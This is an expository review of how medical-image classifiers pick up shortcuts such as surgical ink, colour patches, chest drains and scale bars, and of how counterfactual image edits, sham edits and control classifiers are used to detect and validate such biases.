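Some dermatologists mark the position of a lesion on the skin with a surgical pen. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how these marks affect a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 lesions with and without real marks in gentian violet, a surgical ink, rather than adding the ink digitally. For a third set, they cropped the marks out of the images by hand.

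| Images of the same lesions | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink cut specificity, the share of harmless moles the classifier labelled benign, from 84.1% to 45.8%. The label must have changed from benign to melanoma for at least 41 moles, and for more if any changed the other way. The AUC fell by less than 0.05, so the classifier still ranked most melanomas above most moles. Specificity fell because the ink raised many moles' scores above the threshold for melanoma.

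The accidental differences between any two photographs of a lesion are unlikely to have caused such a large shift towards melanoma, because they should flip diagnoses in both directions. They may still have changed some diagnoses, since Young and colleagues found that many scores cross the threshold between repeat photographs.

The cropped images are harder to interpret. They produced fewer false alarms than the images without ink, so cropping must have changed something besides the ink. It may have removed other clues in the surrounding skin, or the classifier may work better when the lesion fills more of the frame.

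Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. Outsiders can't check this because the classifier and its training data are proprietary. *Skin Deep Unlearning* describes recreating the effect with public ISIC images. The researchers deleted images of harmless lesions with ink marks and duplicated images of melanomas with them, until a new network showed a similar bias. Such an imbalance is therefore enough to cause the bias, although the commercial classifier could have acquired it in another way.

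In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars, the small rulers that show a lesion's size, to images of the same 130 lesions, using six designs from different manufacturers. Specificity was 87.9% without a scale bar, but four of the designs reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier called every mole a melanoma. The other two designs caused no significant drop, so a test with only one design could have missed the problem.

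Surgical ink also varies in colour. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), which describes defects in the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 collection, lists red, blue, purple, green and black as the usual colours. A classifier that passes a test with violet ink might still respond to green ink.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Many ISIC photographs include a coloured oval patch next to the lesion for colour calibration. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and none of 2,506 malignant ones. A classifier could therefore learn that a patch means "benign".

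They trained a VGG16 network on these images, then removed patches from some test images and added patches to others. To remove a patch, they masked it and filled the gap using an inpainting network trained only on images without patches, so that it would paint skin. They widened the masks slightly because a rim of leftover colour might have led the inpainting network to paint the patch back. To add patches, they cut them out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492.

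They repeated both tests on a second classifier, trained after they had removed the patches from the training images.

| Edit | Classifier | Mean absolute difference | Diagnoses flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | Ordinary | 0.268 | 21.1% |
| Patch removed from benign images | Retrained without patches | 0.044 | 0.6% |
| Patch added to malignant images | Ordinary | 0.462 | 69.5% |
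| Patch added to malignant images | Retrained without patches | 0.206 | 33.5% |

Almost all the changes in the ordinary classifier's predictions were in the direction expected from a shortcut. Removing the patch shifted the prediction towards "malignant" for 99.7% of the benign images, and adding one shifted it towards "benign" for 98.9% of the malignant images.

The paper's text gives 69.5% as the share of correctly diagnosed cancers that the classifier missed once the patch was added, but the figure fits only as a share of all 361 cancers. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, or from about 320 detected cancers to 69. The patch therefore hid 251 of the roughly 320 cancers that the classifier had detected without it, or 78%.

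The retrained classifier had never seen a patch, so it can't have learned that patches mean "benign", yet adding one flipped a third of its diagnoses. Nauta and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar object makes the classifier's predictions unreliable. So a classifier can respond to an added object without having learned a shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut here is that the ordinary classifier responded much more strongly and also changed its predictions when a familiar patch was removed.

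The experiment also shows that comparing different images, instead of editing the same ones, can overstate the effect of the patches. The ordinary classifier correctly classified 99.9% of the benign images with patches but only 53.7% of those without, a gap of 46 percentage points. When Nauta and colleagues removed the patches, the first figure fell to 78.8%, a drop of only 21 points. They suspect that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are easier to recognise as benign, which would account for much of the rest of the gap.

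### Why a drain gives away the diagnosis

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air between the lung and the chest wall. The tube is visible on later radiographs and usually means that someone has already diagnosed the collapse. A classifier that relies on drains can miss untreated patients, as Zech and colleagues warned. It can also raise a false alarm if the lung has expanded again but the drain is still in place.

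One way to look for this shortcut is to leave out the images with drains and see whether performance drops. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students search CheXpert until they had found 300 radiographs with both a collapsed lung and a drain. For radiographs from the NIH, they used a radiologist's labels. Each of their test sets had 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. These are the average AUCs for networks trained on 24,000 CheXpert images:

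| Collapsed-lung images in the test set | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

A program that only detected drains would score 1.0 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row. The networks' scores were far from both, so they must also have used other information.

The rows compare different patients, so the gap between the rows isn't a clean measure of how much the models relied on drains. Doctors often drain large collapses and leave small ones to heal, so the images without drains may be harder. A working drain could also bias the comparison in the other direction, because it leaves less air to see.

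These test sets also lack patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, so a network's reliance on drains never caused a false alarm. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a CheXpert test set with 25 patients for each of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, and reports the lowest accuracy among the four groups. This makes the false alarms visible, but with 25 patients per group, a single error changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

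The choice of healthy images matters as much as the choice of sick ones. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on radiographs and medical reports. On NIH images, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the table above. But the healthy images in the drain group were also supposed to show drains. The small gap doesn't show that the classifiers ignored drains, because detecting a drain can't separate sick from healthy patients if both have one.

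The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had produced them for patients without a collapsed lung, and Pedersen and colleagues found three of these patients' images that showed a drain but were labelled as having none. Editing images avoids part of this problem, because the researcher knows which copy should contain the object.

### Painting out the drain

A drain is harder to remove than a coloured patch because it crosses ribs and lung and is partly transparent. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. To edit a radiograph, the method adds noise to it and then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a separate drain detector steers the image towards "no drain", while a penalty discourages other changes. The method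 can also add a drain.

To keep the rest of the picture intact, the program makes its own mask. From halfway through the process, it compares the emerging image with the original at every step, marks the pixels that differ most and restores everything else. If M is 1 for the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere,

new image = M × edited image + (1 − M) × original image

While the steps are running, the program uses a version of the original with a matching amount of noise. No one has to outline the drain. Weng and colleagues trained the drain detector only on patients with the disease, so that it would be less likely to treat the collapsed lung as part of the drain and remove both.

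They tested the method on classifiers with known differences in bias. In the three training sets, 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and in the 50% set the drain did not predict the disease. The last three columns show how the edits changed the classifiers' scores for a collapsed lung.

| Training patients with a collapsed lung who had a drain | AUC, same bias in test set | AUC, balanced test set | Mean absolute difference | Drain added | Drain removed |
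|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The more closely the drain predicted the disease in training, the more the edits changed the scores. This is good evidence that the edits measure how much a model relies on drains, because the disease and the method were the same each time.

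Removing a drain had surprisingly little effect on the most biased classifier, possibly because many of the removals were incomplete. The edits changed the drain detector's confidence by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 when the researchers used the method on pacemakers. A thin tube may be hard to edit in a picture only 224 pixels across. If many removals were incomplete, the table understates how much the classifiers relied on drains.

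The pacemaker results show that the mean absolute difference can be well above zero even when the edits have little consistent effect. For classifiers that detect an enlarged heart, it was 0.36 with the most biased training set and 0.12 with the balanced one. In the balanced case, the average changes in each direction were only 0.01 and 0.02, so most of the 0.12 came from individual increases and decreases that cancelled out. A researcher who tested a single classifier and got 0.12 could easily have mistaken this for a shortcut.

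### Painting out the disease and keeping the drain

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did the reverse, removing the collapsed lung but keeping the drain. This imitates a patient whose treatment has worked. Such patients made up only about 1% of CANDID-PTX, the collection used in the experiment. Its test set had just 16 of them, and editing produced 628 more.

Their diffusion model edits the image to match a written prompt, in this case "No acute cardiopulmonary process", the radiologists' phrase for a normal result. It uses two masks. The "edit" mask covers the collapsed part of the lung, where the model applies the prompt. The "keep" mask covers the drain, where the program undoes any change at every step. The rest of the image can change slightly to blend with the edit, which avoids a visible seam.

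The keep mask is necessary because the generator is itself biased. It learned from hospital radiographs to associate drains with collapsed lungs, and an earlier method that used only written instructions could remove both.

An ordinary classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was right for 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, from which the researchers had removed the collapsed lung. It still diagnosed a collapsed lung in the other 82% or so.

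The experiment shows that what remained after the edit was often enough for the diagnosis, but it doesn't prove that the drain was responsible. The edit also kept everything else that might accompany a collapsed lung, such as signs that staff had X-rayed the patient in bed. Removing the drain and keeping the disease, as Weng and colleagues did, tests whether the drain affects the score. Running both edits on the same classifier could separate the drain's effect from that of the other clues.

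### Traces of the edit and sham edits

An edit can leave traces that people don't notice, such as a patch of skin that is too smooth. The classifier may then respond to these traces instead of the object's removal. To check for this, researchers can make a sham edit, which puts an image through the same process without adding or removing the object they are studying.

Nauta and colleagues used two sham edits. First, they inpainted random ovals in images that had no coloured patch. Most scores hardly changed, and the slight shift was towards "benign". Removing real patches had moved the scores towards "malignant", so traces of the inpainting can't explain the effect of removing them. Second, they took the malignant images and inpainted the area where they had pasted a patch. This did not reproduce the large drops in score that followed the pasting, so the patch had not simply covered up important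 skin.

Sham edits need to be placed as carefully as real ones. Some of the random ovals covered part of the lesion, which lowered the scores. In a few cases an oval erased a ruler and the melanoma score dropped, which may point to another shortcut.

Pérez-García and colleagues used a different check, testing a second classifier that had been trained on another collection to outline collapsed lungs and drains as well as make the diagnosis. It scored 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones. If the edits had left the disease visible or badly damaged the images, this classifier should have failed too. The check can't establish whether the 12-point drop came from poor edits or from the second classifier also relying on drains, though less heavily than the first.

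They got a clearer result when they removed signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 radiographs but kept the markers and other clues to the source. A classifier trained on positive and negative images from different sources was right for 5.5% of the edited images. One trained on images from a single source was right for 76.0%, about the same as its 74.4% on real images.

Even so, a second classifier may be less sensitive to editing traces than the first. The editor works on a compressed version of the radiograph, so even the protected areas are compressed and reconstructed. A suitable sham edit would compress and reconstruct each radiograph without changing its content. The classifier under test would then be run on the results.

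With scores for both versions, the effect of the object can be calculated for each image as

[f(object edited) − f(original)] − [f(sham edited) − f(original)]

The original score cancels out, leaving the difference between the two edited copies. Both copies went through the same process, so they differ mainly in the object.

A sham edit is most needed when the generator redraws the whole picture. Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time to normal radiographs and found that the scores of four existing models also rose for diseases they had not added. They conclude that the models use any sign of illness as a shortcut for others. But their generator often enlarged the heart when they asked for fluid in the lungs, and did so in 35–50% of cases when they asked for other conditions, so a higher score for an enlarged heart is partly correct. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images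 realistic, but they saw no real images for comparison, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes no reader can see. A sham edit, in which the generator redraws each radiograph as normal, would show how much the redrawing alone raises the scores.

### Objects that don't belong in the picture

Some edits produce combinations that are absent from the dataset but could occur in a clinic. No malignant ISIC image in the experiment by Nauta and colleagues had a coloured patch, but a doctor could place one beside a melanoma. Other edits produce images that could not occur, such as a drain that ends in mid-air or a scale bar that passes under a hair. If a classifier changes its diagnosis on such an image, the impossible detail may have caused the change.

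Using real objects, such as the violet ink, avoids this problem. When that isn't practical, researchers can compare artificial objects with real ones on a small sample. *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports that the scale-bar team found no statistically significant difference between digital rulers and rulers on the skin.

Even a realistic edit doesn't show how many patients a shortcut would harm, because that also depends on how often the object appears in a clinic's images. If a model misses 70% of melanomas photographed with a patch because of the patch, and a clinic photographs one melanoma in 100 that way, the model will miss about 7 in every 1,000 melanomas because of patches. If the clinic uses patches for every patient, the model will miss about 700 in every 1,000.

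### Training on edited images

Researchers also add edited images to the training data to break the link between an object and a disease. *PRISM* (2025) describes a classifier that still reported medical devices after an image generator had removed them from radiographs. The researchers attribute this to the link between devices and fluid around the lungs in the training data. After they retrained the classifier with edited images, it correctly reported no device. But the original classifier may have detected remains of the device, and the retrained one may have learned that traces of editing mean "no device". Testing both on real radiographs from patients with fluid but no device would help to rule out these explanations.

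*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment that changed the view of the chest instead of an object. When the bias in the training data was strongest, changing the view altered the predictions at a rate of 0.593. Adding edited images to the training data cut this rate to 0.115, while duplicating the rare combinations of view and disease was less effective.

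Cooke and colleagues found that training with edited radiographs improved the AUC for five of six diseases on real radiographs from other hospitals. The training also created a new bias. Every edited image had only one added disease, and the new model tended to score a disease too low when another was present.

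## Generated counterfactual images read by dermatologists

A researcher who paints out a ruler or a chest drain must already suspect that it matters. Another approach, which doesn't require a prior suspicion, is to have a computer redraw an image until a classifier changes its prediction, and then have doctors name what is different. The new image is a counterfactual like Wachter and colleagues' loan example, in which a small change flips a decision, but it must also look real.

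DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method on five melanoma classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, whose journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports further tests and a longer list of limitations.

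### Training a generator to change a prediction

The generator is a neural network that takes a skin image and a target score, and returns a new image. The classifier under study stays fixed, so this is a fixed-model test. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

total penalty = realism penalty + 3 × similarity penalty + prediction penalty

The realism penalty depends on another network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The penalty is high when the discriminator succeeds. The similarity penalty is the pixel difference between the original image and the generator's attempt to reconstruct it from the altered image. The prediction penalty grows with the gap between the target score and the classifier's score for the new image.

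In one example, the phone app Scanoma gave a lesion a melanoma score of 0.82. The generator produced a benign version that scored 0.08 and a malignant version that scored 0.94. The benign version had a lighter lesion and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by judgement, lowering it from the original method's 100 until people could see the differences between the versions. The size of the changes therefore partly reflects this setting and doesn't measure how far an image must change before the classifier's prediction flips.

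### Five classifiers and two readers

The five classifiers were:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic network that had matched dermatologists in an earlier study
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier from 2018
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two phone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, the team's smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition.

The researchers used two image collections of melanomas and similar-looking harmless growths: 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, which draws on online skin atlases. They trained a separate generator for each classifier on each collection, ten in all, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

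Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible defects. An original image stayed in the study only if, for all five classifiers, its two versions had no visible defects and fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The researchers later dropped another 4% of the images because of defects.

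The dermatologists then saw the benign and malignant versions side by side in random order, without knowing which was which. Pairs from different classifiers were shuffled together. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the version that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences in their own words. After 100 pairs each, they could also choose from a list compiled from those answers.

Comparing two generated versions is safer than comparing a generated image with the original, because any change the generator makes to every image should appear in both versions.

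### What the dermatologists saw

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier in both collections, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. DeGrave and colleagues plot most of the other frequencies without giving numbers, but they report which version had more of each feature. The table lists these results.

| Feature | Dermoscopic images | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
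| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm | Malignant |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Usually malignant |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign | Malignant for some classifiers |
| Lines or net-like texture in the surrounding skin | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others | Not a leading feature |
| Pinker surroundings | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | Less prominent |
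| Darker surrounding skin | A leading feature only for SIIM-ISIC | Malignant |

Dermatologists use many of these lesion features themselves. Irregular pigment networks appeared in the malignant versions for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD. SIIM-ISIC responded most to a blue-white veil, a whitish film over blue pigment. ModelDerm's reversed response to dark lesions is less surprising given that its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs and it did worst of the five on dermoscopic images.

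The dermatologists agreed with Scanoma more often than with any other classifier about which version of an image looked more like melanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with dermatologists is therefore not a good substitute for measuring a classifier's performance.

The classifiers differed more in their response to the surrounding skin. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, suggests that a classifier might respond to hair because its training set happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. The classifier could then treat hair as a sign of melanoma. This fits the results for some of the ordinary photographs, but in dermoscopic images the effect usually ran the other way. Testing the explanation would require the training data, which the makers of the two apps have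 not published. The study shows what the classifiers respond to, but it can't show whether their training data contained a misleading clue.

Pinker surroundings appeared in 42% of the dermoscopic pairs for SIIM-ISIC, the highest share among the five classifiers. The tint often covered the whole image, so the researchers suspected lighting or colour balance rather than inflamed skin. They tested this by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula instead of a generator. The scores moved as the generated pairs had suggested, with a pinker tint lowering DeepDerm's scores and raising Scanoma's.

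This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers changed only the colour. It also shows that a feature's frequency does not reliably predict how strong its effect is. SIIM-ISIC had the most pairs with a pink tint, but the colour shift had its largest average effect on DeepDerm, whose score fell by 0.17.

Darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs. It could reflect a darker skin tone, dimmer lighting, or pigment spreading from the lesion. If skin tone is responsible, the classifiers may raise more false alarms for patients with dark skin. DeGrave tried to separate skin tone from lighting by changing the brightness of the photographs in three ways, but the results varied considerably with the method.

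### When several features change together

A pair of images often differs in several ways at once. Suppose the malignant version has a darker lesion and more brown spots around it, and a researcher could also make the two mixed versions and score all four:

| | Few spots | Many spots |
|---|---|---|
| Light lesion | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Dark lesion | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The dermatologists would see only the images that scored 0.08 and 0.94. They would record both differences, but they couldn't tell that the spots add 0.02 to the score of a light lesion and 0.49 to that of a dark one. They would see the same pair if the scores were 0.08 across the top row and 0.94 across the bottom row, which would mean the classifier was ignoring the spots.

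DeGrave and colleagues tried to prevent the generator from changing features that the classifier ignores. In the original method, the discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had a similar score. The generator could reduce its penalty by copying any feature common among high-scoring images, even if the classifier didn't use it. In the new method, the discriminator compares generated images with real images of every score.

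They tested this change with a classifier trained on images without red dots. They then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train two generators. The generator with the original type of discriminator changed the dot when it edited images to change the classifier's prediction, while the generator with the new type did not.

The test supports the new design, but it used only one artificial dot, placed well away from the lesion. A dark lesion and dark surrounding skin may be harder to separate, because an image with only one of them could look less realistic and so be penalised more. The test therefore does not establish the researchers' claim that every feature that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. DeGrave acknowledges that the method gives no information about interactions between features.

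### What a generator can miss or add

Generators of this design handle large changes of shape poorly, so DeGrave warns that they may seldom alter a lesion's size. This is a serious gap for melanoma, because Bolelli and colleagues found that lesion size alone helps to predict it. A classifier could rely heavily on size without the generated images showing this. The method also gives little information about features that are rare in the image collection, such as stitches.

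The readers also limit what the method can find, because they can't report changes that they don't notice or have no word for. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. The screening may also have favoured features that generators render well, because a photograph was excluded for all five classifiers if the images generated for any one of them had a defect.

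Generators can also add features of their own. Some produced blobs that looked like water droplets, which the dermatologists screened out. The original generator design erased fine hairs and drew faint lines, so an audit that used it might never have found the response to hair. Screening can't remove defects that affect a classifier but that people don't notice.

The researchers trained a generator for Scanoma three times from scratch, and the same main features changed each time. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training, but all three generators could share a design weakness. Rahman and colleagues have since used melanoma classifiers for which the right answer was known to test audits that rely on generated images.

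Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar approach for medical images other than skin photographs. The researchers trained a generator called StylEx to work with a fixed classifier. They applied this method to classifiers for photographs of the front and back of the eye and for chest radiographs, including some that predict race.

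### Predicting a patient's sex from a skin image

Researchers from the same laboratory tried to measure how much of a network's performance a feature explains once people have named it. They studied networks that predict a patient's sex from a dermoscopic image, a difficult task for doctors. They trained five networks on 45,924 ISIC images and tested them on 23,461 images from other hospitals, where the average AUC was 0.78.

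They also tested whether such an ability could harm a melanoma classifier. They built datasets in which sex was linked to melanoma and reversed the link in the test images. When women's odds of melanoma were half of men's in training but double in testing, the external AUC was 6% lower than with no link. With the most extreme reversals, the classifier did worse than guessing. Among the real sources in the ISIC archive, women's odds ranged from about half of men's to slightly higher, so a milder reversal could happen in practice.

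To find the features behind the sex predictions, the researchers sorted images into 20 groups by visual similarity. Hair was far more common in the group with the most images predicted to be of men. They then made hair equally common in the training images of men and women, trained a new network and repeated the search, which this time pointed to stickers that doctors place beside lesions.

The researchers then generated images with a different method from the one used for the melanoma classifiers. This generator learned only to draw skin lesions from lists of random numbers. A program adjusted the numbers until the network's score for "female" rose above 0.95 or fell below 0.05. This failed for about 60% of the starting lists, but the rest produced 1,000 pairs of images for the researchers to compare. The pairs suggested four more features (redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel), and patient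 records suggested age.

To measure how much each feature contributed, the researchers used "removal via balancing", which changes the weights of the test images and leaves their pixels alone. Each image receives the weight

weight = 1 / P(sex | feature)

where P(sex | feature) is the chance that a patient has the recorded sex, given the feature. Suppose hair is visible in 80 of 100 images of men and 20 of 100 images of women. Among the images with hair, each man then has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each woman a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Both groups now count as 100 images, so hair no longer helps to predict sex. The same calculation balances the images without hair.

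The researchers then recalculated the AUC with these weights. They treated the proportional drop in the networks' advantage over guessing as the share explained by the feature.

Hair explained about 37% of the performance, which corresponds to a fall in AUC from 0.78 to about 0.68. All seven features together explained about 44%.

These figures don't prove that the networks used hair. Balancing hair also balances anything correlated with it, which may include the body part shown, so a network that used body parts instead of hair would lose performance too. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate closely correlated features. Painting out the hair and running the same networks again would be a more direct test.

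The result also depends on the test images. Only two contained a sticker, so stickers could explain almost nothing in those images as a whole, even if the networks had learned to use them.

### Testing chest X-ray classifiers for dependence on race

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025; journal version August 2026) starts with a named attribute, self-reported race, and uses a generator to learn what accompanies it in radiographs. It aims for causal counterfactuals, which show how the same patient's radiograph would look if only the patient's race were different.

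Their system compresses a radiograph into a code, and another network changes the code to remove information about race. A diffusion model then uses the code to generate versions of the radiograph as if the patient were Asian, Black or White, and the disease classifier scores each version.

Let f(a) be the classifier's answer for the version with race a (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), and let p(a) be its probability of disease. The published test compares the averages of two quantities over many images:

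f(a) × p(a)  and  Σ f(b) × p(b)

The sum covers all three races b. A paired t-test then flags the classifier as dependent on race if the average difference would have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance.

The formula can't be right as printed. If a classifier ignores race and gives all three versions a probability of 0.9, the first quantity is 0.9 but the sum is 2.7. Dividing the sum by three would fix this case, but if the three races were equally common for every code, the two averages would then match even for a classifier that scored the races differently. The software presumably calculates something else, since the printed formula would flag nearly every classifier that diagnoses disease. A measure of how much the scores vary among the three versions would avoid both problems.

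Ma and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 classifiers for artificial data and 100 for each of two radiograph collections. They counted a classifier as biased if altering the attribute changed its average prediction in more than 20% of cases.

| Data | Biased classifiers flagged | Least biased classifiers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

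A test with a 5% threshold should flag about 5% of classifiers that don't depend on the attribute at all. Some of the flags above that rate may be correct, because the least biased group includes classifiers that depend on it slightly.

The artificial data provide better evidence because the researchers knew the right answers. For the radiographs, they had to estimate each classifier's bias using codes from their own generator, so an error in the generator could affect both the test and the estimate used to judge it.

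Networks that separated real radiographs of two racial groups with an AUC of at least 0.96 scored 0.55–0.59 when converted images replaced those of one group. Other networks, trained to tell generated radiographs from real ones, scored 0.51–0.58. The conversion therefore removed most of the visible difference between groups and left few detectable traces.

These checks don't show that the disease stayed the same, and the check for traces used only healthy patients. If one group's hearts are larger on average in the dataset, the generator may enlarge the heart when it changes the race, much as Cooke and colleagues' generator did when adding fluid. The score of a classifier that uses only the heart would then change, and the test could flag the classifier as dependent on race. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts resembling disease could make a fair classifier fail, and recommend that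 radiologists inspect the images.

Differences in how hospitals take X-rays create the same difficulty. If exposure differs between racial groups in the training images, the generator may change the exposure when it changes the race. A classifier flagged as biased might then be responding to the exposure, which a hospital could correct without retraining the classifier.

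## Checking that the test itself works

Ma and colleagues could check their race test on artificial data because they knew what results it should give. Nobody knows this for an ordinary pneumonia or melanoma classifier, so a wrong result from an edited-image test looks just like a correct one.

Researchers can check a test by running it on classifiers whose behaviour they know. A positive control is a classifier built to depend on a known feature, which the test should find. A null classifier is trained on shuffled labels, so it learns nothing about the disease. Its results show how large a response to expect when there is nothing to find. For positive controls, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers with three strengths of bias towards chest drains. Rahman and colleagues used both positive controls and null classifiers to check a test for melanoma classifiers, and one of their first two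 positive controls failed.

### Seven sliders for skin lesions

Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate images of skin lesions from seven numbers between 0 and 1. Each number controls one item on the 7-point checklist: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, blood vessels, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression (areas where the lesion has faded). The training images came from the ISIC 2020 collection, which has no expert scores for these features, so a network trained on a smaller, expert-labelled collection estimated them.

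The test of a classifier has four steps:

1. Take the seven values of a real image and a fixed pattern of random noise, from which the generator starts.
2. Set one slider to 0, generate an image, and raise the slider to 1 in steps, keeping the noise and the other six sliders the same.
3. Record how much the classifier's melanoma logit changes between the first image and the last.
4. Repeat this from 64 starting points and average the changes.

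The researchers did this once with values from benign images and once with values from melanomas. They added two artificial sets of starting points with very low or very high values.

At first, about 80% of the generator's images fell outside the range of colours that covers 99% of real ones. The average of the starting noise set the overall colour of the finished image, and correcting that average reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

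A second network then measured what each slider did. The sliders for pigment network, vessels, pigmentation and regression each raised their own feature more than any other slider did, but the other three failed this check. The four that passed also changed other features. On images with realistic values, raising the pigmentation slider increased measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and measured veil by 7.2. A classifier's response to a slider therefore can't be attributed only to the feature the slider is named after.

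### A positive control that learned the wrong feature

The first positive controls were two classifiers, one for pigmentation and one for the blue-whitish veil. For each, the researchers ranked the training images by the estimated feature and trained the classifier to tell the top quarter from the bottom quarter. They had decided beforehand that a control would pass if the slider for its target feature produced the largest positive and statistically significant effect in at least three of the four sets of starting points. The pigmentation control passed in all four sets and the veil control failed in all four, so the test was invalid under this rule.

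The control was at least partly to blame. A veil is so rare that only 41 of the 33,126 images had an estimated value of 0.5 or more, and ranking the rest by veil mostly meant ranking tiny differences. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in pigment network. A network trained on these groups could therefore separate them more easily by vessels than by veil. The test results fit this, since the vessel slider moved the control's logit by 4.9 and the veil slider by only 1.2. But the veil slider was also one of the three that had failed the earlier check, so it may have contributed.

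For the next controls, the researchers matched each image that had a high value for the target feature with one that had a low value, the same melanoma label and nearly the same values for the other six features. The two groups differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target feature and by no more than 0.158 in any other feature. The researchers trained four classifiers on such pairs for each of the four features with a working slider, and all 16 passed.

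Counting all 16 classifiers overstates the evidence, because the four for each feature were trained on the same pairs of images. Rahman and colleagues say the unit of validation is the feature, so the result is four out of four features. They also chose the matched design after the first one failed, although they set its pass rules before running it.

Another weakness of the matched controls was that the same network had estimated the features for both the generator and the controls. If it labelled dark hair as pigmentation, both would contain the same error, and their results could agree because of it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with labels from the second network. All 12 controls for pigment network, vessels and pigmentation passed, but regression had too few pairs to test. Some circularity remains because both networks were trained on the same expert-labelled images.

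A faulty control can also make a poor method look good. TCAV, a widely used method, collects example images of a concept, finds the direction in a network's internal features that separates them from other images, and checks whether moving in that direction raises the network's score. It found the target in only 11 of the 16 matched controls, but it passed the faulty veil control. Its veil examples came from the same estimates as the control's labels, so they had the same surplus of blood vessels.

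### What classifiers respond to when they have learned nothing

The first null classifier's small responses were weak evidence that the test worked, because its scores hardly varied for any image. Their standard deviation on real photographs was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. The null classifier's largest response to any slider was 0.091 logits, about 2% of the typical 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. When the researchers divided each response by the classifier's own standard deviation, that proportion rose to 47%.

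They then trained 17 more null classifiers. Across all combinations of classifier, slider and starting set, 13% of the responses were positive and statistically significant. The ranking rule for positive controls would have accepted four of the 18 null classifiers as pigmentation detectors.

These responses can be perfectly real. A network trained on shuffled labels still calculates its score from the image, and that score may rise steadily as a lesion darkens. The significance test asked whether one fixed classifier responds consistently over many generated images, and the answer can be yes for a classifier that has learned nothing about melanoma. To show that a response comes from learning the diagnosis, researchers need to compare it with the responses of null classifiers:

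| Slider | Average response of six melanoma classifiers | Exceeded by only 5% of null classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Regression | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Blood vessels | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Responses are in standard deviations of each classifier's own scores. The response to the pigment network slider did not exceed its null limit. The limits are rough because there are only 18 null classifiers, and a result would exceed all 18 by chance 1 time in 19 (5.3%).

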